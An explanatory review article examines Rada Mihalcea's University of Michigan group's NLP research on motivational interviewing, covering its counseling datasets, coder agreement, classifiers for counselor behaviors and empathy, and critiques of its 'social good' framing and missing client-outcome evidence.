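# Rada Mihalcea's Research on Counseling Conversations and Mental Health

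## Why Mihalcea's group studies counseling, and what it means by social good

Rada Mihalcea is a computer scientist who directs the University of Michigan's AI Lab and works on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language. Since 2016 she and several colleagues have published studies of what counselors say to clients. They want software that can tell skilled counseling from poor and give trainees feedback on their sessions. Most of this work concerns one counseling style, motivational interviewing.

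Kenneth Resnicow, a professor of health behavior at Michigan's School of Public Health, wanted to try NLP on motivational interviewing and approached Mihalcea, whose doctoral students took it up, according to *Collaboration Stories*, an undated profile from e-HAIL, a Michigan program that pairs AI researchers with clinicians. Mihalcea does this research with a team, and other people lead some of it. Verónica Pérez-Rosas, a research scientist, is first author of the 2016 paper that began the series and of a 2019 paper on what makes a good counselor. *Rethinking the Alignment of Psychotherapy Dialogue Generation with Motivational Interviewing Strategies* (2024) cites later work with other first authors, including a paper led by Do June Min on rewriting counselor replies and one led by Siqi Shen with Mihalcea and Pérez-Rosas.

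### Motivational interviewing and how coders score it

Motivational interviewing (MI) is a style in which the counselor draws out the client's own reasons for changing a behavior. Counselors use it with people who smoke, drink or take drugs, people trying to eat better or exercise, and some clients with depression or anxiety.

Suppose a client says, "I know I should quit, but a cigarette is the only break I get all day." One counselor answers, "Smoking is wrecking your lungs. You should try the patch." The advice may be sound, but the client didn't ask for it and will probably start defending the cigarettes. A counselor practicing MI might say instead, "You'd like to stop, and you're worried about losing the one part of the day that's yours." This is a reflection, which restates what the client said. It is a complex reflection because it adds a meaning the client only implied. "So the cigarette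 is your break" would be a simple one. The counselor hopes the client will go on to talk about wanting to stop, which practitioners call "change talk". They call arguments for carrying on as before "sustain talk".

Researchers commonly use the Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity (MITI) scheme to judge how well a counselor does this. A trained coder works from the recording and a transcript, usually in two passes. In the first pass, the coder scores the whole session from 1 to 5 on each of empathy, partnership, cultivating change talk and softening sustain talk. In the second, the coder counts specific counselor behaviors. Pérez-Rosas, Mihalcea and colleagues used ten of the codes for these behaviors in *Building a Motivational Interviewing Dataset* (2016).

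| Behavior code | What the counselor does | Place in MITI |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Asks the client something | Question |
| Simple reflection | Repeats or rephrases what the client said | Reflection |
| Complex reflection | Gives it back with added meaning or emphasis | Reflection |
| Seeking collaboration | Shares power or acknowledges the client's expertise | Fits MI |
| Emphasizing autonomy | Leaves the decision with the client | Fits MI |
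| Affirming | Picks out something positive about the client | Fits MI |
| Persuading without permission | Tries to change the client's mind, uninvited | Goes against MI |
| Confronting | Disagrees, corrects, shames or moralizes | Goes against MI |
| Persuading with permission | Persuades while respecting the client's choice | Neutral |
| Giving information | Explains without advising or warning | Neutral |

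These codes depend on what a sentence does in the conversation, which its grammar doesn't always show. In one of Pérez-Rosas and colleagues' examples of persuading without permission, the counselor brings up all the risks of smoking and then asks what is keeping the client from making a plan. A program that looked for question marks would code this incorrectly.

MITI rates only the counselor. A high score means that the counselor practiced MI faithfully, but the client may still go on smoking. Researchers still use MITI, and now apply it to language models as well. Jha, Shivaprakash and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models*, used it to rate ten language models in the counselor's role, and all ten scored between fair (above 3.5 overall) and good (above 4). If a language model can earn those scores by composing suitable replies, it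 is harder to treat a good MITI score as evidence that a client got better.

### Measures of agreement and accuracy

Software that learns from human coders can only be as trustworthy as their labels, so researchers have two coders label the same sessions and check how closely they agree. The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures this agreement for scores and counts. It is roughly the share of the variation in those numbers that comes from real differences between sessions rather than between coders. An ICC of 1 means the coders agree fully, and researchers in this field call 0.75 or higher excellent.

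Cohen's kappa measures agreement on individual labels, correcting for the agreement expected by chance. If two coders agree on 80% of utterances, and chance alone would have produced 60%, kappa is (0.80 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60), or 0.5. ICC can be high even when kappa is low. For example, two coders who each count twelve reflections in every long session and three in every short one will have a high ICC, even if they often picked different sentences. That disagreement is acceptable to someone who only wants a total for the session, but not to a trainee who wants to know which sentence went wrong.

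The software's results also need to be corrected for the majority baseline, which is the accuracy a program would reach by always guessing the more common class. If 60 of 100 sessions are good, a program that calls every session good is right 60% of the time, so a reported accuracy of 65% is only five percentage points better than the baseline.

Accuracy is nearly useless for judging how well a program detects rare behaviors, so researchers use the F-score. If ten of 1,000 utterances are confrontations, a program that never reports one is 99% accurate. A second program that flags eight utterances and gets four right is also 99% accurate, because it makes four false alarms and misses six real cases. The F-score combines precision (the share of flagged cases that are right, here 0.5) with recall (the share of real cases found, here 0.4) in the formula 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).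 The first program scores 0 and the second scores 0.44.

### The case for automation

Pérez-Rosas and colleagues estimated in 2016 that a 30-minute counseling session can take 2.5 hours to transcribe and about another hour to code with MITI. If a counselor held twenty such sessions in a week, transcribing and coding them all would take 70 hours, which clinics are unlikely to pay for. Speech recognition can now do much of the transcription, but an expert still needs about an hour to code each session. So coders look at a sample of sessions, often for a research trial, and most counselors can expect little detailed feedback after their training.

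The 2016 paper gives three uses for software that could do the coding. It would let researchers evaluate MI automatically and study how MI works by relating what counselors do to clients' later health. It would also give counselors feedback to improve their skills. The paper provides a set of 277 sessions with expert labels for building such software.

The collaborators describe their goals differently. In the e-HAIL profile, Resnicow speaks of counselor training, but also of "baby steps towards developing an AI therapist". These products carry different risks, because a counselor can ignore a training tool's poor advice, while an automated therapist's mistakes affect a client directly. In the same profile, Mihalcea is interested in the technical problem of building a system that talks less, listens more and gets the other person talking. She also credits clinicians with keeping the computer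 scientists "in check" by making sure they solve the right problems.

### What "social good" means here

Mihalcea uses the phrase "social good" about the research as a whole. In e-HAIL's *Shaping the future of AI*, an undated interview, Mihalcea calls AI for social good a major focus and describes founding an initiative, NLP for Positive Impact, to help NLP researchers work on pressing social problems. The interview lists mental health among the lab's social priorities, along with healthcare, climate change and poverty. When the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main professional body in NLP, made Mihalcea a fellow in 2025, its citation included "the advancement of NLP for social good".

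Mihalcea doesn't apply the phrase "social good" to the counseling studies in either interview, and the 2016 paper refers instead to public health and better evaluation. Two papers on social good that Mihalcea co-wrote do make the connection. *How Good Is NLP?* (Jin, Chauhan and colleagues, 2021) lists "psychotherapy and counseling" as an example of research that serves health and well-being, citing the group's 2019 counselor paper. It also cites a sister project, a program that guided people in writing about the stress of the pandemic, using techniques partly taken from motivational interviewing. e-HAIL reports that the program's users felt less stress but describes no comparison group, so some of them might have felt better without it.

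In the second paper, *Beyond Good Intentions*, Gonzalez, Jin and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier to identify NLP papers on social good. Two researchers labeled 5,000 papers to train it, and the team then ran it over some 76,000 papers, of which about 13% qualified. The labeling guide lists "psychocounseling" among the qualifying topics. Annotators saw only titles and abstracts, so they judged a paper by its topic and apparent use, not by whether it had helped anyone. Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and hope that later work will collect data on the real-world impact of each line of research. LeFevre, Zeng and colleagues (2025) reuse the classifier in *Good Intentions Beyond ACL* and admit that social good is hard to define. They note that EMNLP 2025 was the first major NLP conference to name the topic in its call for papers.

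*How Good Is NLP?* sets a more demanding standard. It starts from a researcher's choice: given these skills and these possible projects, which one would do the most good? To decide what counts as good, Jin and colleagues suggest weighing an act by duties, by consequences and by character, and ruling out anything that is wholly unacceptable on one of those counts. Next they sort research into four stages. These run from basic theory through building blocks and applicable tools to deployed products. For a deployed product they would take each area of life that it touches, multiply the scale of use by the good or harm done there, and add up the results. For earlier research they propose a sum over all the products that might grow out of it:

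I(t) = Σ p(x) · c(t, x) · I(x)

Here t is the research and x is a possible product. The term p(x) is the probability that somebody manages to build the product, c(t, x) is how much the research contributed to it, and I(x) is the good the product does once people use it.

In these terms, a program that recognizes reflections is an applicable tool that might lead to a training system for counselors. Better accuracy raises the chance that somebody can build the system, and may also raise the program's share in it. But we can learn very little from accuracy about I(x), which depends on whether counselors who use the system improve and whether their clients are better off. If not, I(x) is zero, and even a very accurate program contributes nothing through that route.

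Jin and colleagues then borrow a rule of thumb from research on charitable priorities, which favors problems that are important, neglected and tractable. What matters is the difference that one more unit of effort makes, compared with the best other use of it. They finish with a checklist:

- Who benefits from the technology, and who might it harm?
- Do underprivileged groups gain?
- Does it serve a priority such as health or education?
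- How much does it improve lives directly, for instance in years of healthy life?
- Does it repair a problem that NLP caused, or address one outside the field?

Jin and colleagues apply the checklist to six areas of research, from machine translation to social media, but not to counseling. Some of its questions are easy to answer for counseling, since better counseling would serve health and addresses a problem that NLP did not create. The question about healthy years can't be answered without data on clients. Jin and colleagues say that nobody can yet calculate these quantities exactly, and they advise against using the framework where the stakes are high, so it is best read as a list of what one would need to know.

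### The objection to the label

Critics of "AI for good" argue that a worthy aim and a working system do not guarantee a benefit. Green, in *"Good" isn't good enough*, complained in 2019 that computer scientists rely on vague notions of what is good and rarely consider what social change their tools bring about. Abeba Birhane, who leads the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, goes further in an interview that the AI Now Institute published in 2026, wanting governments to demand sound empirical evidence for claims of benefit and the term "AI for good" to be dropped. Nemkova, Indukuri and Charles (2026), in *Whose Good, Whose Place?*, found support for the critics' concern when they surveyed 112 papers on AI agents for social good. Only 28 reported any real-world deployment or even a small-scale test. They worked mostly from titles and abstracts, so they may have missed some trials,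 but probably not enough to change the overall result.

Part of this criticism does not apply to the Michigan group, though the demand for evidence does. Birhane mainly criticizes large companies and the idea that software can settle political problems. A tool for training counselors, planned with a specialist in the counseling method, is far more modest.

Wilder and Zhou (2025) give the best reply in *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact*. They argue that research can have social value even if the researchers don't deploy it themselves. A new method may change how practitioners do their own analysis, and a careful study may show that a simple tool is good enough, which matters to organizations that cannot maintain a complicated one. If every project had to produce both a new algorithm and a working deployment, researchers would steer their partners toward whatever was publishable.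 This seems right, and it applies well to the early counseling papers, because somebody had to collect and label sessions before anyone could build a feedback tool.

But Wilder and Zhou also want much stricter evaluation of systems that researchers do deploy, because the field tends to treat deployment as the end of the work. An early paper can reasonably claim that its work might help. Showing that counselors or clients are better off requires studying them, and it is fair to hold a research program to that standard once it has run for several years and begun to produce tools.

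So three questions matter when reading these studies. Does the software measure the quality of counseling, or only something that correlates with it in a particular set of recordings? Do counselors who receive its feedback improve more than counselors who don't? And do their clients benefit, for example by quitting smoking?

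## Evidence from recorded counseling sessions

Two more papers in 2017, one on recognizing behavior codes and one on empathy, used the 277 labeled sessions from 2016. All three papers depend on expert coders' judgments, so it matters who was in the recordings and how much the coders agreed.

### The 2016 dataset

Pérez-Rosas and colleagues started with 284 recordings. In about half of them (138), students on a graduate MI course counseled standardized patients, who play clients so that trainees can practice and have no habit of their own to change. Another 121 came from two clinical trials, one with smokers and one with people taking HIV medication. The rest were 18 short demonstrations from YouTube and Vimeo and seven coaching calls to patients after surgery. After the team dropped a few recordings with errors, 277 sessions remained, with 97.8 hours of audio.

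To protect the speakers, the team cut names and places from the recordings and discarded the video. The trial sessions already had transcripts. The team hired workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to transcribe the other sessions turn by turn, including false starts, fillers and long pauses.

Three counselors with MI experience then divided the sessions among themselves and, over about three months, marked each stretch of counselor speech that showed one of the ten behaviors. The abstract describes 22,719 counselor utterances "annotated with 10 counselor behavioral codes", but only 15,886 have a code. The other 6,833 are neutral speech, much of it short responses such as "yeah" and "right".

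| Behavior code | Utterances | ICC (session totals) | Kappa (single utterances) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 5,262 | 0.97 | 0.64 |
| Complex reflection | 2,876 | 0.97 | 0.49 |
| Simple reflection | 2,690 | 0.89 | 0.34 |
| Persuading with permission | 2,100 | 0 | none |
| Giving information | 1,017 | 0 | 0.28 |
| Seeking collaboration | 614 | 0.03 | 0.42 |
| Persuading without permission | 598 | none | none |
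| Affirming | 499 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Emphasizing autonomy | 141 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Confronting | 141 | none | none |

(The published counts add up to 52 more than the published total.)

### How far the coders agreed

The agreement figures come from ten randomly chosen sessions that two people coded separately. In the abstract, Pérez-Rosas and colleagues report "excellent agreement at session level", with ICCs from 0.75 to 1. That is the standard range for excellent agreement, but only three of the ten codes fall within it. The abstract also gives the lowest kappa as 0.31, although the code for giving information scored 0.28. The three codes with excellent agreement cover about two-thirds of the coded utterances, so the abstract's description is fair for most of what counselors said but not for most of the behaviors that MITI distinguishes.

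In the 2017 behavior-coding paper, the group reasonably attributes the low scores to low counts. If nearly every session contains two or three affirmations, the sessions barely differ, and one or two disagreements can push the ICC to zero. The kappas for affirming and seeking collaboration are in fact higher than the kappa for simple reflections. A zero ICC therefore leaves the coders' reliability on these codes unknown rather than proving that they disagreed.

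The sample contained almost no confronting or uninvited persuasion. The group attributes this to experienced counselors avoiding these behaviors, but half of the recordings are of students, and coders found about 27 such utterances per ten sessions across the full dataset. The ten sampled sessions averaged 26 minutes, close to the trials' average of 27 and far above the students' 15, so the random draw probably favored the trials' trained counselors. The omission matters for training because trainees particularly need to hear about confronting a client or pushing unwanted advice. Jha and colleagues avoided this problem in their 2026 benchmark by adding 15 transcripts of poor MI to 85 drawn at random.

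The coders also had trouble telling simple reflections from complex ones. They both heard a reflection in 208 utterances but chose the same type in only 135 of them, or 65%. In 62 of the 73 disagreements, the same coder chose "complex", which suggests the two had different thresholds for what counts as added meaning.

### Recognizing behavior codes

Pérez-Rosas, Mihalcea and colleagues, in *Predicting Counselor Behaviors in Motivational Interviewing Encounters* (2017), trained software to assign the codes. Kathy Goggin and Delwyn Catley, who had led the two clinical trials, were among the co-authors. The team described each utterance with four sets of features:

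- N-grams, which are counts of single words and word pairs.
- Word categories, such as tentative or anxious words, from a standard psychological dictionary called LIWC, along with 146 words that are frequent in reflections.
- Similarity between the types of words the counselor used and those in the client's neighboring turns.
- Syntax, meaning grammatical patterns from an automatic parser, which can pick up openings like "it sounds like".

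The main classifier was a support vector machine, which learns a weight for each feature and labels an utterance according to the weighted total. The team trained it on four-fifths of the data, tested it on the rest, and repeated this until each fifth of the data had been used for testing.

| Task | Majority baseline | Best accuracy | Best features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions against all other counselor speech | 76.8% | 90.6% | Syntax |
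| Reflections against all other counselor speech | 75.0% | 82.6% | All four sets |
| Reflections against other coded behaviors | 64.0% | 86.8% | Syntax |
| Simple against complex reflections | 52.0% | 67.2% | Word categories |

The abstract's "up to 90%" figure is for questions, the easiest behavior to recognize. The most useful syntactic cue was the question mark, which a person had typed after listening to the recording.

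Reflections matter more in MI, but the gain in detecting them was smaller. The software reached an F-score of 0.67 when distinguishing reflections from all other counselor speech. It found about two-thirds of the reflections, and about three in ten of the utterances it flagged were not reflections. N-grams alone reached 82.5% accuracy, so the other features added almost nothing. Syntax did help separate reflections from other coded behaviors, raising accuracy from 83.5% to 86.8%. But the team ran that test after removing neutral utterances, nearly a third of what counselors said, and a working tool would have to filter these out itself.

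The software matched the expert labels for simple and complex reflections 67.2% of the time, about as often as one expert coder matched another (65%), though the two figures come from different samples. Accuracy rose as the team added training data, and they suggest that more data might help further. That is plausible, but more labels from coders who disagree this often won't bring accuracy close to 100%.

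The software did badly on the other seven codes. Using n-grams, it found 47% of the cases of giving information, with a precision of 0.56. It found 7% of confrontations, and nine in ten of the utterances it flagged as confrontations were false alarms. A gated recurrent unit, a neural network that reads words in order, found 17% of confrontations, but with a precision of only 0.05.

The group cites the small number of training examples for several of these codes. That must be part of the reason for the poor result on confrontations, which had only 141 examples, but it can't explain the result on persuading with permission. The coders labeled 2,100 cases of it, twice as many as for giving information, and the n-gram classifier found only 15% of them. Whether a counselor has permission to persuade often depends on what the two people said earlier, and n-grams from a single utterance don't include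 that context.

The team also built separate reflection classifiers for sessions on medication, smoking and diet, with accuracies between 85% and 89%. They conclude that training data on the same health topic is "desirable but not essential". The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because they seem to have trained and tested each classifier within one topic. A direct test would train a classifier on smoking sessions and test it on diet sessions. The counts are also puzzling, because the paper lists 7,312 reflections across the three topics but only 5,566 in the whole dataset.

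Researchers can now code MI without training a classifier on labeled sessions. *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients* (2026) uses GPT-5.2, a general-purpose language model, to assign the full set of MITI labels from written instructions. *Leveraging Multimodal Self-Consistency Reasoning in Coding Motivational Interviewing for Alcohol Use Reduction* (2026) codes clients' speech from audio without a manual transcript. Labeled sessions are still useful for training and comparison, and *Examining Spanish Counseling with MIDAS* (2025) provides a set in Spanish. Reliability remains a problem because checking a model's labels also requires experts who agree with each other.

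### The empathy study

A supervisor can't tell from a count of reflections whether the counselor understood the client. In *Understanding and Predicting Empathic Behavior in Counseling Therapy*, Pérez-Rosas, Mihalcea and colleagues (2017) used 276 of the sessions to try to predict MITI's overall empathy score. Two raters scored 20 sessions with moderate agreement (ICC = 0.60).

The five-point scores were skewed, so the team called scores of 1 to 3 low and 4 or 5 high, which gave 179 high-empathy sessions and 97 low-empathy ones. This split makes some small disagreements look large, because a session that one rater scores 3 and another scores 4 counts as both low and high. The team doesn't report how well the raters agreed on high against low. In *Rate My Therapist*, Xiao, Imel and colleagues (2015) had the same ICC of 0.60 in an earlier study and a good kappa of 0.74 for high against low.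 But their high and low groups averaged 5.9 and 2.2 on a seven-point scale, so the sessions were easier to tell apart.

Highly rated counselors said less per turn than their clients did, and less than counselors with low ratings. This fits the emphasis on listening in motivational interviewing. The client also affects how much the counselor talks, since a client who arrives ready to talk makes it easier for the counselor to say little and still seem understanding.

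**Style matching.** Linguistic style matching measures how similarly two speakers use function words, such as pronouns, articles and prepositions, over a stretch of conversation. Gonzales, Hancock and Pennebaker (2010), in *Language Style Matching as a Predictor of Social Dynamics in Small Groups*, calculate it for each type of word from the percentages p₁ and p₂ that the two speakers use:

matching = 1 − |p₁ − p₂| / (p₁ + p₂)

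If pronouns make up 5.7% of one person's words and 6.4% of the other's, the matching score for pronouns is 1 − 0.7/12.1, or 0.942. The overall score is the average across word types and falls between 0 and 1. In an experiment with small groups of students, members of groups with higher matching liked each other more. In the counseling sessions, matching rose as the conversation went on and was higher when the counselor had a high empathy rating.

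**Style coordination.** Matching doesn't show who is following whom. Linguistic style coordination does, by measuring how far one speaker's use of a type of word makes the other more likely to use it in the next reply. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Lee and colleagues (2011), in *Echoes of Power*, define it as:

coordination = P(reply contains the word type, given that the previous turn did) − P(reply contains the word type)

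Suppose a client uses an article in 60% of all replies, but in 70% of replies to turns in which the counselor used one. The client's coordination toward the counselor is the difference, 0.10. Two people who use articles equally often match perfectly, even if neither coordinates with the other.

Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues linked coordination to power. In the US Supreme Court, lawyers echoed the justices more than the justices echoed them. On Wikipedia, however, administrators echoed other people more than ordinary editors did. They had already done so before their promotion and did it less afterward, so both personality and power seem to matter.

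The counseling results are hard to interpret in these terms. Clients' average coordination toward counselors was −0.030, and counselors' toward clients was −0.038. Both numbers are negative, which means that, on average, each speaker was slightly less likely than usual to use a type of word just after the other had used it. Pérez-Rosas and colleagues conclude that clients coordinate more and that counselors therefore hold more power. The difference is statistically significant but small, at 0.8 of a percentage point.

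Counselors with low empathy ratings echoed their clients' prepositions, auxiliary verbs and personal pronouns more than highly rated counselors did. The group suggests that confrontational phrases built on words like "I", "should" and "have" may explain this. They interpret the result as a sign that empathic counselors keep control of the conversation. A 2016 study of text-message counseling by Althoff, Clark and Leskovec, which the group cites, offers some support, since the more successful counselors in it also echoed less. But clients in low-empathy sessions also echoed their counselors more, on most types of function word. If echoing is a sign of lower power, the two results conflict about how much power those counselors had.

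The team measured how closely counselors' and clients' vocal pitch moved together from turn to turn. When counselors replied to clients, pitch was more similar in the low-empathy sessions. The group suggests that a counselor who copies a distressed client's pitch may amplify the distress. When clients replied to counselors, pitch was more similar in the high-empathy sessions, though the group reports a significant difference only near the start. All the correlations were weak, below 0.15.

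The team identified themes by looking for nouns that tended to occur in the same sessions, leaving out words tied to a health issue, such as "cigarette". They scored each theme, with a score above 1 meaning that it was more prominent in high-empathy sessions. A theme they called "concerns" scored 2.52 and "goals" 1.57, while two they called "persuade" scored 0.64 and 0.46. The researchers chose these names themselves, and some words belong to more than one theme. "Routine", for example, is in both a "persuade" theme and "motivation", which scored 1.10.

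### How well the software predicted empathy

The team gave all these measures, along with n-grams and thousands of other features of language and sound, to a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It predicted each session's label after training on all the other sessions. The best version used only language features and classified 221 of the 276 sessions correctly (80.07%). Always guessing "high" would get 179 right, 42 fewer.

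| Features | Accuracy | Sessions right | F-score, low empathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guessing "high" | 64.9% | 179 | 0 |
| Pitch similarity | 64.9% | 179 | 0 |
| Talk time and turn length | 71.0% | 196 | 0.40 |
| Style matching and coordination | 73.2% | 202 | 0.44 |
| Topics | 75.7% | 209 | 0.57 |
| N-grams | 78.6% | 217 | 0.58 |
| All language features | 80.1% | 221 | 0.62 |

The classifier using pitch similarity labeled every session high-empathy, so it scored the same as the baseline, with an F-score of 0 for low empathy. N-grams alone did nearly as well as all the features combined, so the measures of conversation are more useful for describing empathic sessions than for detecting them.

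A supervisor would mainly want to find the sessions with low empathy. The published scores imply that the best version found 44 of the 97 low-empathy sessions and wrongly flagged only two high-empathy ones. Its warnings would be worth following up, but it would miss more than half of the low-empathy sessions.

The group also reports that adding sound to language improved the detection of low empathy, with an F-score of 0.71. That figure can't be right, because for 276 sessions it is incompatible with the accuracy of 79.35% and the high-empathy F-score of 0.86 in the same table row. A score of 0.61 would fit, and would mean that adding sound brought no improvement.

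Some of the remaining gain may come from identifying the kind of recording. Students, trial counselors and demonstrators probably differ in both vocabulary and empathy ratings, so the software could use n-grams typical of one group to predict that group's usual rating. Holding out one session at a time doesn't prevent this, because the training data still includes other sessions from the same source, and perhaps often from the same counselor. Testing on a source excluded from the training data would be more convincing.

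### What happened to the clients

Both 2017 studies find language features associated with expert ratings, but neither examines how those features relate to what clients did afterward. Outcome data existed for at least the two trials, and the results give little reason to treat a good rating as a substitute for that data.

In *A randomized trial of motivational interviewing* (2016), Catley, Goggin and colleagues assigned motivational interviewing (MI), health education or brief advice to 255 smokers who had little desire to quit. Within six months, 52.0% of the MI group had tried to quit, compared with 60.8% of the health education group and 45.1% of the brief advice group, but the differences were not statistically significant. Tests confirmed that 2.9% of the MI group, about three people, had stopped smoking. That is too few to learn which counselor phrases help smokers stop, though the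 quit attempts might have supported a modest analysis.

The HIV trial, *A Randomized Controlled Trial Examining the Efficacy of Motivational Counseling* (Goggin, Gerkovich and colleagues, 2013), combined MI with cognitive behavioral therapy. Supervisors rated how well the counselors conducted their sessions, and the average was 6.2 out of 7. Yet after 48 weeks, patients who had received only this counseling were taking 69.3% of their doses, compared with 75.5% under standard care, and the groups did not differ significantly over the trial. Within the counseling group, patients with better counselors may still have done better. To find out, researchers would have to link the session ratings to each patient's record.

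Outside researchers would struggle to do that because privacy limits access to such recordings. When Wu, Balloccu and colleagues released AnnoMI, a set of 133 conversations, they called it the first publicly and freely accessible dataset of expert-annotated therapy dialogues, which implies that the 277 sessions were not openly available. Cohen, Zisquit and colleagues still described annotated public MI datasets as scarce in *Motivational Interviewing Transcripts Annotated with Global Scores* (2024). In *Analyzing the Quality of Counseling Conversations* (2018), Pérez-Rosas, Sun and colleagues say they turned to public videos because of ethical and privacy restrictions on therapy data in general.

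## Evidence from public videos of good and bad counseling

People who teach motivational interviewing often post demonstrations online, and some also film bad counseling to show what to avoid. In 2018 the Michigan group began collecting these videos, which gave it conversations it could share and many examples of deliberately poor counseling.

### How the group built the dataset

For the first version, Pérez-Rosas and colleagues searched YouTube and Vimeo for skilled counseling with the phrases "good MI", "effective MI" and "role play MI", and for poor counseling with "bad MI", "ineffective MI" and "how not to do MI". A video had to show one counselor and one client discussing a change in behavior for at least three minutes, with little narration or music. The team then watched the videos to check that each matched its description. This left 151 conversations, 72 of high quality and 79 of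 low quality. A classifier labeled 87.4% of them correctly, compared with 52.3% for always guessing low quality.

In *What Makes a Good Counselor?*, Pérez-Rosas, Wu and colleagues (2019) used much the same method to build a larger set of 259 conversations, 155 of high quality and 104 of low quality. Most last 5 to 20 minutes and deal with smoking, drinking, drugs, weight or taking medication. Some show professional counselors giving demonstrations, and the rest show psychology students practicing with each other. In one low-quality example, a client admits to drinking every other weekend, and the counselor expresses concern and asks whether the client can't think of anything better to do.

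The team cut the opening titles and took the transcripts from YouTube's automatic captions. Software is poor at telling speakers apart in medical conversations, so people labeled each turn as the counselor's or the client's. Two undergraduates trained in MITI then marked 1,981 questions and 1,180 reflections. On 20 conversations that both students coded, their counts agreed closely, with ICCs of 0.96 for questions and 0.94 for reflections. The 2018 paper gives the same figures for the same sample size, so the check was probably done on that paper's smaller set. Neither paper reports how often two people agreed on whether a conversation was good or bad, although every later result depends on that label.

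The dataset is still in use. *PAIR-SAFE* (2026), a study of AI mental health support, draws its counseling conversations from the 259.

### How good and bad conversations differed

| What the group compared | Result in high-quality conversations | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Client's words per turn | More (average 31, against 22) | Yes |
| Counselor's words per turn | About the same (average 36, against 33) | No |
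| Reflections per turn | More | Yes |
| Questions per turn | About the same | No |
| Counselor's positive sentiment | More | Reported as a difference, without a test result |
| Counselor's negative and neutral sentiment | About the same | No |
| Style matching and coordination | Higher | No test reported |
| Topics | More on motivation and encouragement | No test reported |

The group concludes that good counselors probably "speak less and listen more", but the averages support only the claim about listening. Good counselors used 811 words per conversation and bad ones 423, because the good conversations were longer, and the good counselors' turns were no shorter. The difference was larger for clients, who used 674 words in good conversations and 273 in bad ones, so the counselor's share of the words was about 55% in good conversations and 61% in bad ones. A trainee might learn more by trying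 to draw the client out than by trying to say less.

The group used an automatic tool to measure the sentiment of each turn. Good counselors were more positive throughout, especially at the start and the end, where people greet and thank each other. The group doesn't report checking the tool against human judgment on these transcripts. A different tool, which the group later checked on Spanish counseling, labeled 192 of 300 utterances correctly.

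The topic results are weaker than their summary suggests. On the scale from the 2017 empathy study, scores above 1 mean a theme is more prominent in the better conversations. The counselors' "motivation" theme scored 1.62 and "encourage" scored 1.22. But "persuade", which the group associates with bad counseling, scored 0.93, and the group itself treats scores that close to 1 as showing little difference. Two counselor themes are both called "plan", and one scored 1.27 while the other scored 0.77. Among clients, "reasons to change" was slightly more prominent in the bad conversations (0.94), the opposite of what one would expect from motivational interviewing.

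### What the classifier learned

The group then trained support vector machines to label each conversation as high or low quality, again holding out one conversation at a time.

| Features | Accuracy | Conversations right (of 259) |
|---|---|---|
| Always guessing "high" | 59.8% | 155 |
| Number and length of turns | 72.6% | 188 |
| Style matching and coordination | 72.6% | 188 |
| Sentiment | 74.5% | 193 |
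| Hand-coded questions and reflections | 79.5% | 206 |
| Word categories | 80.3% | 208 |
| Topics | 81.1% | 210 |
| N-grams | 87.3% | 226 |
| All features | 88.0% | 228 |
| All except style matching and coordination | 86.1% | 223 |
| All except topics | 88.0% | 228 |
| All except hand-coded behaviors | 88.0% | 228 |
| All except n-grams | 76.4% | 198 |

N-grams accounted for nearly all of the improvement over the baseline. Adding every other feature raised the number of correctly classified conversations by two, and a net gain of two can't be statistically significant in a test of this kind. Pérez-Rosas and colleagues describe the improvement from combining their features with n-grams as significant, which is fair only in comparison with the baseline.

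Without n-grams, the classifier got 198 conversations right using all the other features, fewer than it did using topics alone. This suggests that it had too many features for so few examples. The two style measures each covered 74 word categories at five points in each conversation, which could come to 740 numbers. When these measures were removed, the classifier got five fewer conversations right. The group takes this drop as confirmation that alignment matters to counseling quality, but it is weak support given this much noise among the features.

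Accuracy stayed the same without the hand-coded questions and reflections, which is the result with the most practical value. The group suggests that software could therefore bypass manual coding. That seems right for judging a whole conversation, but not for giving feedback on single replies. People had also separated the speakers and judged all 259 conversations before the software analyzed them.

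The published scores imply that the full classifier found 93 of the 104 bad conversations and wrongly flagged 20 good ones. This is far better than the 2017 classifier did with low-empathy sessions. The videos were probably easier to classify, since many of their makers meant to show counseling at its best or worst. Good conversations also averaged about 1,485 words and bad ones 696, so if the n-gram features were raw counts, the classifier may have told some conversations apart by length alone.

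Two rows of the table need caution. The dataset contains only 155 good conversations, but the classifier would have had to recognize 179 to get the published F-score for sentiment and 173 to get the one for the number and length of turns.

### The circularity problem

When labeling conversations as high quality, the team looked for reflective listening, questions, support for the client's decisions and collaboration. For low quality, it looked for a counselor who failed to listen, confronted the client and gave advice without permission. Finding more reflections in the "high-quality" group is therefore partly a result of how the group was chosen. The team doesn't mention this problem in the paper.

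The classifier results fit this reading. In 2019, the hand-coded behaviors were represented by three numbers per conversation (the count of questions, the count of reflections and the ratio between them), and a classifier using only those numbers labeled 206 conversations correctly. In 2018, the hand-coded behaviors were the best single set of features, at 83.4%. We would expect these results if the people assigning the labels were listening for reflections.

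Some findings are less affected than others. Asking questions was also on the list for high quality, yet good counselors didn't ask significantly more of them per turn. The amount the client spoke wasn't on the list, so the difference in client speech is better evidence. However, the client in a "how not to do MI" video usually knows the video's purpose and may speak less to illustrate bad counseling.

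To avoid this circularity, the group would need a measure of quality that doesn't depend on the counselor's technique, such as client outcomes. Good technique and good outcomes don't necessarily go together. *Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective* (2023), a meta-analysis of 43 samples, found virtually no relation between the presence of empathic reflections and how well therapy worked. It found weak support, short of statistical significance, for reflections of change talk in particular. How well a reflection fits what the client has just said may matter more than whether the counselor uses one.

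Predicting how clients themselves judge a conversation also appears to be much harder than predicting a label based on technique. In *Large-scale Analysis of Counseling Conversations*, Althoff, Clark and Leskovec (2016) tried to predict whether people who had texted a crisis line felt better afterward. Their classifier reached 68.7% accuracy using the whole conversation, compared with 50% for guessing, since good and bad outcomes were equally common in the data. They attribute part of that accuracy to closing lines such as "I'm glad you feel better." The two tasks differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, but the 88% accuracy on the videos is not a reason to expect similar accuracy in predicting clients' outcomes.

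### Can demonstrations stand in for real sessions?

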